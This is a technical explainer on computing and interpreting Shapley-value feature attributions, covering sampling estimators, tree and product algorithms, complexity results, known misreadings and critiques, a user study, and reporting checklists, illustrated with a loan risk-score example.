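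In the loan example, a single order gives debt a credit of either 6 or 12, which is always 3 points from the true value of 9. The standard deviation is therefore 3, so averaging over 100 orders reduces the standard error to 0.3, and averaging over 900 reduces it to 0.1.

Running each order together with its reverse often removes much of this error. If debt switches before late payments in one order, it switches after them in the reverse, so debt gets 6 once and 12 once, which average to exactly 9. One such pair of orders also gives exact attributions for any model whose joint effects involve only two features at a time, because each joint effect goes to one feature in the first order and to the other in the reverse.

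Averaging over an order and its reverse still leaves an error when three features have a joint effect. If the model is x₁ · x₂ · x₃ and every feature goes from 0 to 1, the order x₁, x₂, x₃ attributes the whole output to x₃, and the reverse order attributes it to x₁. The average gives attributions of 1/2, 0 and 1/2, but the correct value is 1/3 for each feature.

Occasionally a reverse order adds nothing. Suppose a model returns 1 if x₁ is on and exactly one of x₂ and x₃ is on, and 0 otherwise. If only x₂ comes before x₁ in an order, only x₃ comes before it in the reverse, and x₁ gets a credit of 1 both times. If both or neither come before x₁, its credit is 0 both times. For x₁, the pair is no more accurate than a single order and takes twice as much computation. To see whether pairing helps, the user can calculate the standard error, which must be based on the pair averages because the two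 orders in a pair are not independent.

With 30 features and 100 baselines, one pair of orders per baseline takes about 5,900 model runs. Exact enumeration would take 107 billion.

### Weighted regression

KernelSHAP fits an additive formula to the coalition values, and this formula must exactly match the model's outputs for the baseline and the explained input.

The loan example shows why this produces Shapley values. The two coefficients must add up to 15. Debt alone raises the score by 6 and late payments alone raise it by 3, so the remaining 6 points are their joint effect. Least squares adds 3 of these points to each coefficient, because two errors of 3 have a smaller sum of squares than any other pair of errors that add up to 6. The coefficients are therefore 9 for debt and 6 for late payments.

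With more than three features, the regression also needs KernelSHAP's weights, which are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has a weight of 0.0014. The 20 coalitions of size one or nine carry 39 percent of the total weight of all 1,022 partial coalitions, so a program that can evaluate only a few coalitions does well to start with them.

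If the regression weighted all coalitions equally and the formula did not have to match the two end points, the coefficients would be Banzhaf values instead of Shapley values. A feature's Banzhaf value is the average of its marginal contributions over all coalitions, with equal weight. For x₁ · x₂ · x₃, the Banzhaf values are 1/4 each, so they add up to 3/4 rather than 1.

When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, KernelSHAP samples some of them and fits the regression to the sample. The accuracy depends on the sampling rule. A program can draw coalitions in proportion to either their weights or their leverage scores, which measure how strongly a single observation can influence a regression fit. Here, a coalition of size s has leverage 1/C(n, s), so every size has the same total leverage. To sample by leverage, a program draws a size at random, then a coalition of that size, and adjusts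 the regression weights to compensate.

With ten features, five-feature coalitions make up 7 percent of the draws when sampling by kernel weight and 11 percent when sampling by leverage. The extra draws help because a coalition with half the features provides more information about the differences between attributions than its small weight suggests. Witter and colleagues treat LeverageSHAP, a 2025 method by Musco and Witter that uses leverage sampling, as one of the two best estimators for an arbitrary value function. The other, RegressionMSR, uses a proxy model.

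### Proxy models

An additive formula cannot represent joint effects, so in a sampled regression these effects behave like noise. A more flexible proxy model can learn some of them. It takes n yes-or-no inputs that record which features are present, and it learns to predict the coalition value. If the proxy is an ensemble of decision trees, the program can calculate the proxy's Shapley values exactly without running the original model again.

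The program can partly correct the proxy's errors. By Linearity, the attributions for the original model equal those for the proxy plus those for the proxy's errors. Suppose a proxy for the loan example learns the separate effects but misses the joint one, and predicts 3, 9, 6 and 12 instead of 3, 9, 6 and 18. Its attributions are 6 and 3. The errors are 0, 0, 0 and 6, and their attributions are 3 and 3. Adding the two sets gives 9 and 6, the attributions for the original model.

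With many features, the program can only estimate the attributions of the errors. It usually does this by maximum sample reuse (MSR), which uses each sampled output for every feature, with a positive or negative sign, as exact enumeration does. MSR is noisy when applied directly to the model's outputs, because its variance grows with the square of the outputs, not of the differences between them. Adding 1,000 points to every loan score would change no attribution but make the estimates much worse. MSR is far more precise when applied to the proxy's errors, which are usually small.

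*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to interactions, the joint effects of two or more features, with a method called ProxySHAP. With n features and a fixed number of samples, the paper's bound on the variance of MSR grows with log n for single-feature attributions and with n for pairwise interactions. Going from 10 to 1,000 features therefore triples the first bound and multiplies the second by 100.

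Their experiments are consistent with this pattern. On 32 tabular datasets, correcting the proxy's errors improved the estimates of Shapley values. For interactions between pairs of features, the correction helped when there were enough samples, but it helped less as the number of features grew. For interactions among larger sets, it could make the estimates worse even with a moderate number of features. As a rule of thumb, they recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. This limit matters most for interactions, since the correction was generally effective for single features.

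Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than KernelSHAP-IQ and ProxySPEX, two earlier estimators of interactions, often by orders of magnitude in relative mean squared error. This comparison doesn't show how much ProxySHAP would improve on KernelSHAP for ordinary attributions.

A corrected tree proxy is probably the best option when each model run is slow, because training the proxy adds little to the total time. For a fast model, paired random orders are simpler and give a reliable standard error. ProxySHAP uses the same sampled coalitions to train the proxy and to correct it, so the variance bound does not strictly apply to the result.

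### Exact values for decision trees

Chen and colleagues point out that algorithms for a specific type of model are much faster than general ones. For example, interventional TreeSHAP calculates Baseline Shapley exactly for one baseline at a time. Its developers published it without a proof that it works, and Laberge and Pequignot later supplied one.

The algorithm relies on the fact that a tree's output is a sum over its leaves. Each leaf contributes its value if the input passes every test on the way there, and zero otherwise. For a given leaf, the algorithm compares the explained input and the baseline at each test:

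- If both inputs fail a test, no hybrid input can reach the leaf, so the leaf contributes nothing.
- If both pass, the feature's source doesn't matter for that test.
- If only the explained input passes, the feature must take its explained value.
- If only the baseline passes, the feature must take its baseline value.

A leaf also contributes nothing if two tests make opposite demands on the same feature. Otherwise, let a be the number of features that must take their explained values and b the number that must take their baseline values. Only one combination of these a + b features reaches the leaf, so almost every term in the Shapley formula is zero. A leaf with value v adds

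v × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!

to each of the a features, and subtracts

v × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

from each of the b features.

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a small tree that asks whether debt is above 2 and whether late payments are above 2. Its four leaves have the values 3, 6, 9 and 18. The explained applicant (3, 4) passes both tests, and baseline A (1, 1) passes neither:

| Leaf | Debt value needed | Late-payment value needed | Added to debt | Added to late payments |
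|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | explained | explained | +9 | +9 |
| 9 | explained | baseline | +4.5 | −4.5 |
| 6 | baseline | explained | −3 | +3 |
| 3 | baseline | baseline | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| **Total** | | | **9** | **6** |

The program walks down the tree from the top and doesn't have to visit every leaf. If both inputs take the same branch at a split, it follows only that branch. If they take different branches, it explores both and records which input the feature's value must come from on each. If it meets the same feature again further down, it follows the branch that the recorded input takes.

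For one tree and one baseline, the amount of computation is proportional to the number of nodes in the tree and doesn't depend on the number of features. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each has 127,000 nodes, so 100 baselines require at most 12.7 million node visits, which is a small computation.

Laberge and Pequignot use the same reasoning to compute exact Shapley–Taylor interaction indices, which separate the individual effects of features from their joint effects. They also adapt the algorithm to groups of features, such as the yes-or-no columns that encode one categorical field. The Python library shapiq computes exact interactions against a background set for tree models from scikit-learn, XGBoost and LightGBM.

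### Speed-ups for path-dependent TreeSHAP

Much of the recent work on faster tree algorithms concerns the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, which uses the tree's stored row counts and no baseline. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, compare the running times of its variants. In the table, D is the depth of the tree and k is the largest number of different features on any path to a leaf. Interventional TreeSHAP appears in the first row for contrast:

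| Algorithm | Version | Work per tree and explained input | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional TreeSHAP | interventional | nodes × number of baselines | Slow with a large background set |
| TreeSHAP, GPUTreeSHAP | path-dependent | leaves × D² | Slow for deep trees |
| FastTreeSHAP v2, Woodelf | path-dependent | leaves × D | Preparation time grows exponentially with D |
| Linear TreeSHAP | path-dependent | nodes × D | Numerically unstable |
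| TreeGrad-Shap | path-dependent | nodes × k/2 | Still slower for paths with many features |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | path-dependent | nodes × 8 | Not strictly exact for paths with many features |

Quadrature-TreeSHAP replaces the sum over coalitions with an integral, which it evaluates at eight fixed points. In tests, eight points were enough to reach machine precision. On 12 XGBoost models, it was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on CPUs, and 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as GPUTreeSHAP on GPUs.

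XGBoost's developers have merged the new CPU code for the release after version 3.2.0. The SHAP library calls XGBoost's own code to compute path-dependent values, so its users will also get the speed-up for those values, but not for Baseline Shapley.

### Models that multiply

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) uses the structure of models that are sums of products, with one factor per feature, to calculate Baseline Shapley and averaged-baseline Shapley. These models include trees, Cox models of survival times, and logistic regression if the user explains the odds.

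For a single product, let uⱼ be the factor by which the output changes when feature j switches from its baseline value to its explained value. If the product equals 1 at the baseline, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) × ∫₀¹ Π (1 − t + t·uⱼ) dt,

where the product runs over all the other features. Here t is the probability that each of the other features is present, and the integral averages over all values of t from 0 to 1.

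The second term of the risk score, debt · late payments, is such a product. Its value is 1 for baseline A, and the factors are 3 for debt and 4 for late payments. The formula gives debt 2 × 2.5 = 5 points and late payments 3 × 2 = 6 points, the same as the Shapley formula gave for this term.

Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration, evaluates the integral exactly with half as many points as there are features. For this product, one point at t = 0.5 is enough. Fewer points suffice if the user accepts a small error. Mohammadi and colleagues provide a formula for determining the number of points in advance.

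For a survival model with 396,065 features, the exact calculation took about five minutes per explanation on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of up to one millionth in each attribution reduced this to 0.36 seconds. The guarantee covers only integration error, not rounding errors or the error from using a limited background set.

### Why some models are hard

Attributions for trees and products are easy to compute because the structure of these models makes it unnecessary to check every coalition. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) examines which other models allow this. In the paper, a problem is tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size and the number of features. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also give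 polynomial-time algorithms for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. The terms coNP-hard and #P-hard have similar meanings, with coNP-hard applying to proving that no solution exists and #P-hard to counting solutions.

| Model | Baseline Shapley | Averaged-baseline Shapley, data rows | Conditional SHAP, data rows | Conditional SHAP, independent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
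| Linear regression, single decision tree, ensemble that adds up its trees | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Ensemble of trees that takes a vote | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | not polynomial unless P = coNP | not polynomial unless P = coNP | no result given | NP-hard |
| Recurrent neural network with ReLU units | coNP-hard | coNP-hard | no result given | NP-hard |

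Marzouk and colleagues also prove that the easy cases in the first row stay easy for averaged-baseline Shapley when the background data is given as a hidden Markov model, a probability model with unobserved states, instead of a list of rows. Computing Conditional SHAP from such a model is #P-hard even for a single decision tree.

When an ensemble adds up the outputs of its trees, Linearity lets the user explain each tree separately and add the attributions. This does not work when the trees vote, because the output then depends on whether the total passes a threshold, and the attributions of the separate trees no longer determine those of the ensemble. The same XGBoost model can therefore be easy to explain in terms of its raw score and hard to explain in terms of its predicted class.

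The proof for voting ensembles uses 3-SAT, the well-known hard problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C", can all be true at once. Marzouk and colleagues translate any such list into an ensemble. Each variable becomes a feature that is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the explained input, so the hybrid inputs cover every combination of true and false. One extra feature acts as a switch. For each of the m conditions, a tree votes yes if the condition is true and the switch is on. Another m − 1 trees always vote no, so yes wins only if all m conditions are true.

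The switch raises the output for combinations that satisfy every condition and leaves it unchanged for all others. Its attribution is therefore positive if at least one such combination exists, and zero otherwise. An algorithm that could calculate this attribution quickly for every ensemble could also be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

For neural networks, the proof uses weighted voting. Suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 votes. The smallest can join the largest to pass a motion that needs 51 votes, but can never change the result if the motion needs 52. With many shareholders, nobody knows a fast general way to find out whether a particular one can ever change the result. A small neural network can compute the outcome of such a vote, and a shareholder's attribution shows whether they can change it, so computing attributions is hard even with a single baseline.

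These results are about the worst case, and some neural networks are still easy to explain. A network with ten features needs only 1,024 runs per baseline. The results also concern exact values, and approximate ones are often easy to get. If a model's output lies between 0 and 1, a feature's credit in any one order lies between −1 and 1, so averaging over 10,000 random orders gives a standard error of at most 0.01 for any number of features.

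Sampling can't reliably distinguish zero from a very small number. In the 3-SAT example with 30 variables, suppose only one combination works and half of its variables are true. The switch then has an attribution of about 0.0000000002, and a program that samples orders will almost certainly return zero. This error is harmless for most purposes, but a sampled attribution of zero can't prove that a lender's model never uses a protected characteristic. A lender that needs such proof should inspect the model's inputs instead.

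### Checking the result

A first check is whether the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x'). If they don't, the program may have used the wrong baseline or explained the wrong output. Individual attributions may still be badly wrong even when the sum is correct.

In the loan example, a single random order attributes 6 points to debt and 9 to late payments. These add up to the correct total of 15, but each is off by 3 points and the wrong feature ranks first. Every order gives the correct sum because the intermediate outputs cancel out. KernelSHAP also gives the correct sum, however few coalitions it samples, because its regression has to match both end points.

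The attributions can add up to the correct total even when some of the recorded model outputs are wrong. Suppose a bug records the score for debt alone as 5 instead of 9. The attributions become 7 for debt and 8 for late payments, which still add up to 15. In the full Shapley formula, each partial hybrid's output adds to some attributions exactly what it subtracts from others, so the total depends only on the model's outputs for the baseline and the explained input.

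The standard error is more informative. The user can keep adding orders until the largest standard error among the features is small enough for the purpose, such as 1 percent of the total gap. Ranking competing features takes more orders than estimating a single attribution to the same precision, because the errors in their attributions tend to have opposite signs. In the loan example, debt's lead over late payments is 9 points in half of the orders and −3 points in the other half. The standard deviation of the lead is 6 points, twice that of either attribution, so estimating the lead to a given precision takes four times as many orders.

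For methods without a simple standard error, such as sampled regression and proxy models, the user can repeat the calculation with a different random seed and then with twice as many samples. Large changes mean that there were too few samples. Little change suggests that sampling error is small, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that every run shares, such as a wrong baseline value. When the attributions are averages over a background set, it helps to keep the background rows fixed so that changes between runs come only from the sampled coalitions.

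Another test is to add a column of random numbers that the model never uses. Its correct attribution is zero, so with sampled regression or MSR, any other value roughly indicates the noise in the real attributions. The test can't measure the noise from sampling random orders, because that method always gives an unused feature exactly zero.

The most reliable check is to run the program on a case whose answer is known, such as the risk score from the loan example, which should give 9, 6 and 0. For the real model, the user can pick an applicant who differs from the baseline in only about ten features, calculate the exact attributions from about a thousand hybrid inputs, and compare them with the estimator's results at its usual number of model evaluations. Errors may be larger for an applicant who differs in more features, so it is worth repeating the comparison with the largest number of differing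 features for which exact calculation is practical.

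## What the attributions show, and what to report with them

In the loan example with baseline A, debt has an attribution of 9 points. This means that if we start from the baseline and switch the features to the applicant's values in random order, the score rises by an average of 9 points when debt switches. The number describes one model, one output scale, one applicant and one baseline. People often read more into it, but most of these interpretations hold only for certain kinds of model.

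### Common misreadings

A feature can have a positive attribution even when raising it would lower the output. Suppose a model returns x(4 − x), the baseline is 0 and the explained value is 3. The output goes from 0 to 3, so the attribution is 3. But the slope at x = 3 is −2, so raising x further lowers the output.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that returns 2 − (x − 1)². A person with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, and any change to x would lower it. If x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the population, the average score is 0 and the averaged attribution is 2. A single baseline at x = 0 gives an attribution of 1. Either attribution could still encourage the person to raise x.

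A zero attribution is just as easy to misread. If the explained value in the first model is 4, the output is 0 at both the baseline and the explained value, so the attribution is 0, although the slope at x = 4 is −4. With several features, effects of opposite sign can also cancel within a single comparison. Suppose a model returns x₁(1 − 2x₂) and both features go from 0 to 1. Switching x₁ first raises the output by 1, and switching it second lowers the output by 1, so its attribution is zero even though switching it changes the output in either order. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a cancer-trial study that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on survival.

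A feature's attribution is not the amount the prediction would change if the feature rose by one unit, though Sarpong and Commey report that published papers have claimed it is. In the loan example, late payments have an attribution of 6, but one more late payment adds 3 points, and going from four late payments back to one removes 9.

This matters to an applicant who wants a different decision. Suppose the lender declines anyone who scores above 10. With one late payment, the same applicant scores 9 and gets the loan. Subtracting the 6 points attributed to late payments from the original score of 18 gives 12, which wrongly suggests that a better payment record would not have helped. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the effect of changing one feature alone is only one of the marginal contributions that the attribution averages.

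An attribution is also not a causal effect in the world. Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression* warns that attributions reveal only the patterns a model has found. A feature may have a large attribution without any real relationship to the outcome, or a small one because the model doesn't use a strong relationship that exists. The page also warns that attributions alone can't establish that a model is fair or of good quality.

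### What a user can infer about the model

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a theorem about the first two misreadings. A user sees a feature's attribution and has to decide which of two ways the model responds to small changes in that feature near the explained input, such as whether the output rises or falls. The user's decision rule has a specificity, which is its lowest probability of being right over all models of the first kind, and a sensitivity, which is the same for the second kind. The theorem states that the two add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin already achieves.

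A feature's attribution doesn't show how the model's output responds to small changes in that feature near the explained input. For example, the models x and x(4 − x) both go from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 3 at the explained input x = 3, so both give an attribution of 3. But at x = 3, the first has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of −2. Knowing the outputs at the baseline and the explained input doesn't help distinguish the models, because those are the same too. Two models can also behave identically near the input and have different attributions. If the second model returned 4 for every x below 2, its curve around x = 3 would stay the same, but its attribution would change from 3 to −1.

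The theorem applies to methods that satisfy Efficiency and a version of Linearity. This version requires that, if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function and baseline values. Baseline Shapley and averaged-baseline Shapley meet both conditions. Conditional SHAP fails the second when features are correlated, as the copied-feature model shows, so the theorem applies to it only when features are independent.

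There are two further assumptions. At least some baseline values must lie outside the small range the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. The set of possible models must also be flexible enough to include both kinds of behaviour near the input and to vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't.

The best reply is therefore to use what is known about the model. If a lender has built its model so that the score never falls when debt rises, x(4 − x) is not a possible model and the theorem doesn't apply. Bilodeau and colleagues say that a limit on how steep the model can be is not enough. The theorem limits what a user can infer from attribution methods that satisfy their axioms. It is therefore misleading to summarize it, as Sarpong and Commey do, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of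 desirable properties.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the inference fails. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the explained input is 1. They state that the attribution and the slope differ in sign for at least a quarter of these models whenever the average of xⁿ over the baselines is between 1/2 and 1. This condition seems incomplete. With n = 2 and a single baseline of −0.8, the signs differ for 31 percent of models, but with a baseline of 0.8 they differ for only about 2 percent, although x² is 0.64 in both cases.

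Their experiments are better evidence. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets (five tabular and three image) and tested each dataset's ten networks on the same 20 randomly chosen cases. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature slightly would give a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Methods based on local slopes sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

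For tabular data, the SHAP values in these tests were averages over 100 baseline rows. The researchers tried single baselines only with Integrated Gradients, where an all-zeros baseline generally did worse than one that set every feature to its minimum. They therefore didn't test Baseline Shapley directly, but it compares the same kind of distant inputs, so there is little reason to expect it to predict small changes better.

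They recommend running the model on the change in question instead. To find out what one fewer late payment would do, the lender can enter three instead of four and read the score, which is 15. To check whether any small change in a feature matters, the user can try several values at random. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the user wants to detect an output change of 0.01 within a range of 0.05. By their formula, five runs detect it with a probability of at least 92 percent. For ten features that may change together, the user needs roughly 20,000 runs.

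### When an explanation narrows down the possibilities

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, consider everything a user might learn about a model from an explanation. They start with all the models consistent with what the user already knows, keep those that produce the observed output, and then keep those that also produce the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step not only rules out models but also reduces the Rademacher complexity of the set, which measures how well the models in it can fit random noise.

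By this standard, SHAP values are informative about shallow trees but not about decision trees in general, unless the provider guarantees that the values change little in a region around the explained input. The analysis covers both averaged-baseline Shapley and Conditional SHAP. It usually assumes a continuous data distribution, so it doesn't directly cover a single baseline, but the same problem occurs there. Suppose a large enough tree returns the usual risk scores for the eight hybrid inputs in the loan example and 0 for every other input. The attributions are still 9, 6 and 0, but an otherwise identical applicant with a debt of 3.1 would score 0.

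Günther and colleagues conclude that without a guarantee of simplicity or stability, current local explanations are "meaningless". That conclusion seems too strong when an explanation is used only to describe one comparison. If the lender tells the applicant that debt accounts for 9 of the 15 points between them and the reference applicant, that is correct even for the strange tree. The criticism is much more serious for an outside auditor who hopes to learn from a few such explanations how the lender treats everyone else.

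*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and recommends attributions for groups. The loan example shows a related limitation. Returning debt to its baseline value lowers the score by 12 points, returning late payments lowers it by 9, and returning both lowers it by 15. Separate attributions for the two features can't match all three effects, because 12 and 9 don't add up to 15, but a single attribution for the group gives the combined effect exactly.

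### Features that guarantee the output

Other critics use a logical definition of relevance. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values in the explained input guarantee the model's output, whatever values the other features take. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show that exact Shapley values can be zero for relevant features and non-zero for irrelevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends this result to yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

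These results concern averages over the possible values of absent features, but the problem also affects a single baseline, as a small example shows. A model has three yes-or-no features, a, b and c. It returns 1 if b and c are both "yes", or if a is the only "yes", and 0 otherwise. The input being explained has "yes" for all three features, and the baseline has "no" for all three.

Fixing b and c at "yes" guarantees an output of 1. Fixing a and only one of the others does not, because the output is 0 if the third feature is "no". So b and c are relevant and a is irrelevant, but Baseline Shapley gives 1/3 to each of the three. Averaging over all eight possible inputs as baselines gives 1/24 to a and 7/24 to each of b and c. This average equals Conditional SHAP when the eight inputs are equally likely, so all three methods give the irrelevant feature a nonzero attribution.

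A relevant feature can get zero even more easily. Suppose a model returns 1 only if b and c are both "yes", and the baseline has b at "no" and c at "yes". If c is also "yes" in the input being explained, it gets zero because its value matches the baseline, although the model's output depends on it.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that the two approaches address different questions. The model in the first example does use a, and switching a on by itself raises the output from 0 to 1. The attribution records that effect, whereas relevance concerns guarantees that hold for every possible input. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply. If a feature of "paramount importance" can get zero, the paper finds no way to interpret the numbers without misleading people. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem to the coalitions and argues that some of them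 should not count at all.

The reply seems right for a user who wants to compare two inputs, though the criticism seems right if the user wants to know which facts were enough to settle a decision. The two approaches agree in the important case where moving any feature towards its explained value never turns a 1 into a 0, and the baseline holds the least favourable value of every feature. The model then returns 1 for a hybrid input exactly when the input's coalition guarantees an output of 1, so relevant features get positive attributions and irrelevant ones get zero. Outside such cases, it is unclear how often the conflict arises in trained models, and the critics leave the question of how common the functions that produce it are to further research.

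### Copies, products and false fronts

Kumar and colleagues combine objections that apply to different versions of the method. One objection concerns duplicate features. Suppose B and C are always equal, and the user removes C by rewriting the model to use B twice. The model's output stays the same on all real inputs, but the Conditional SHAP attribution of a third feature, A, can change. With three features, the effect of A alone has a weight of 1/3 and its effect when B is present has a weight of 2/3, whereas with two features each has a weight of 1/2.

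Baseline Shapley has this problem only if the model uses both copies. Suppose the model multiplies A, B and C, where C is a copy of B, and all three go from 0 to 1. A gets 1/3, but if the user rewrites the product as A · B², A gets 1/2. Switching B and C as one block solves the problem for Baseline Shapley.

Their objection to products applies to all three versions. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same share of the output, even if one has a value of 10 and another a value of 1. A single baseline of zeros gives the same result, because the output stays at zero until the last feature switches. Splitting the joint effect equally is unhelpful here. With a baseline of (1, 1), though, the attributions for the input (10, 1) are 9 and 0, so the objection depends partly on using zero as the baseline.

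A more worrying problem is that models can be built to produce misleading attributions. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the unrealistic hybrid inputs that KernelSHAP uses. Suppose a model decides real applications purely by a protected characteristic, but uses home ownership for any record it classifies as artificial. The applicant and the baseline differ in both fields, and the model classifies every hybrid of the two as artificial. Its output is then 1 for exactly those coalitions that include home ownership, so home ownership gets an attribution of 1 and the protected characteristic gets 0.

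The deception would fail with a baseline that shares the applicant's home-ownership status but not the protected characteristic. Home ownership would then get zero attribution, and the protected characteristic would get at least part of the total. Exact Conditional SHAP avoids the deception because it uses only records that can occur.

Kumar and colleagues also compare Shapley values with how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. An average output is a poor alternative to compare against, since there may be no input that produces it. A single baseline is better for this purpose because it provides a specific alternative.

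But people also prefer some causes to others. In an example from research on explanation, a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has either of two mutations. People tend to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. If a long-winged beetle with both mutations is compared with a baseline beetle that has neither mutation and the wrong temperature, Baseline Shapley gives 2/3 to temperature and 1/6 to each mutation, which at least ranks them as people would. If the long-winged beetle has only one mutation, temperature and that mutation get 1/2 each, so the attributions no longer reflect people's preference for temperature.

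### Whether people decide better

Even a well-chosen comparison may not help the person who receives it. In one study that Kumar and colleagues review, Kaur and others found that many data scientists misunderstood SHAP results and trusted them too much when deciding whether a model was ready for use. In another, Weerts and others found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

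The most relevant study for comparing baselines is *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, an April 2026 audit by Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues. They tested eight Shapley versions with 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets, which covered maternal health, consumer credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud. Each participant reviewed some cases with no explanation and others with different Shapley versions, in random order and without knowing which version they saw.

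The screen showed the model's risk score and the raw data. In the explained cases, it also showed the four largest attributions with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The researchers estimated the effect of each version while controlling for case difficulty, prediction error and the participant's experience.

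The table gives odds ratios with standard errors for five of the eight versions. A value above 1 means better odds than with no explanation for accuracy and confidence, and better odds than with the average explanation for clarity.

| Version | Correct decision | Rated clear | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley, zeros | 1.04 ± 0.20 | 0.57 ± 0.06 | 1.20 ± 0.15 |
| Baseline Shapley, means | 1.05 ± 0.21 | 1.17 ± 0.14 | 1.49 ± 0.19 |
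| Averaged-baseline Shapley | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.18 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 |
| Independently shuffled features | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.52 ± 0.19 | 1.20 ± 0.16 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.23 ± 0.14 | 1.58 ± 0.20 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but people felt more confident with Conditional SHAP, a version with a mean baseline, and a version whose baselines are the nearest inputs with a different decision. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could encourage automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The study gives a lender no reason to assume that explanations help, though it doesn't establish that they made people follow wrong predictions more often.

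The study also can't rule out a useful effect on accuracy. For the mean baseline, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5, which is compatible with a moderate benefit or harm. Accuracy depended far more on the model, since participants were much more likely to be wrong when its score was wrong.

The zero baseline did noticeably worse than the mean baseline on clarity. The median review also took about 16 percent longer with the zero baseline than with no explanation, although the researchers conclude that the choice of version had no meaningful effect on review time. The zero baseline may have done worse because an all-zeros record makes little sense for data such as age and blood pressure, but the experiment didn't test this. The paper also doesn't describe showing participants the baseline values, so the experiment may understate how useful attributions can be when the baseline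 is stated.

The attributions came from neural networks trained to imitate KernelSHAP, because fraud systems need answers within milliseconds. The networks picked the same leading feature as KernelSHAP in 90 percent of cases for the zero baseline and 83 percent for the mean baseline, but only 63 percent for Conditional SHAP. Differences between Conditional SHAP and the others therefore partly reflect how poorly the networks approximated it.

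The study also found that common numerical tests of explanations, such as how quickly the model loses confidence when the program removes the top-ranked features, did not predict which explanations people found clear. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence. A good score on such tests may help a developer find faults in the program, but it is not evidence that an applicant or an analyst will understand the result.

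### What to report

Two proposals from 2026 aim to prevent the misreadings above. In one, Sarpong and Commey offer researchers a ten-item checklist that covers the model and its output, the features and their grouping, the baseline, the treatment of absent features, the sampling method, the axioms, the estimation error, two kinds of test result, and the known weaknesses that apply. They argue that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one.

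The second proposal is for readers who are not experts. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, want providers to attach a card listing which conclusions are valid for this particular explanation. In their SHAP example, a doctor sees that a 43-year-old patient's age has an attribution of −0.22 for heart disease. The doctor might assume two things that need not be true: that similar patients have similar attributions, and that if older patients have higher attributions, this patient's predicted risk would rise with age.

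The loan example shows how the second assumption can fail. With baseline A, a fifth late payment adds 3 points to the score, but the attribution for late payments rises by only 2, from 6 to 8. The attribution for debt also rises, from 9 to 10, so a reader who compares only the attributions for late payments would underestimate the effect. In a model with stronger interactions, the other attributions can change so much that the output moves in the opposite direction from the feature's own attribution.

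To check for this, the card plots the age attributions of the 50 patients most similar to the explained one. The plot also has lines for the largest and smallest changes in the prediction, found by varying each patient's age and rerunning the model. If the two lines are close together, the doctor can read the plot as the approximate effect of age in this group. If they are far apart, the card warns against this reading.

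A theorem supports the check. Suppose that, within the group, the variance in each feature's attribution due to other features is at most ε. Then a model that adds up one curve per feature matches the original with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. With ten features and an ε of 0.0001, the bound is 0.01. The proposal uses averaged-baseline Shapley, but a lender can run the same check with a single baseline.

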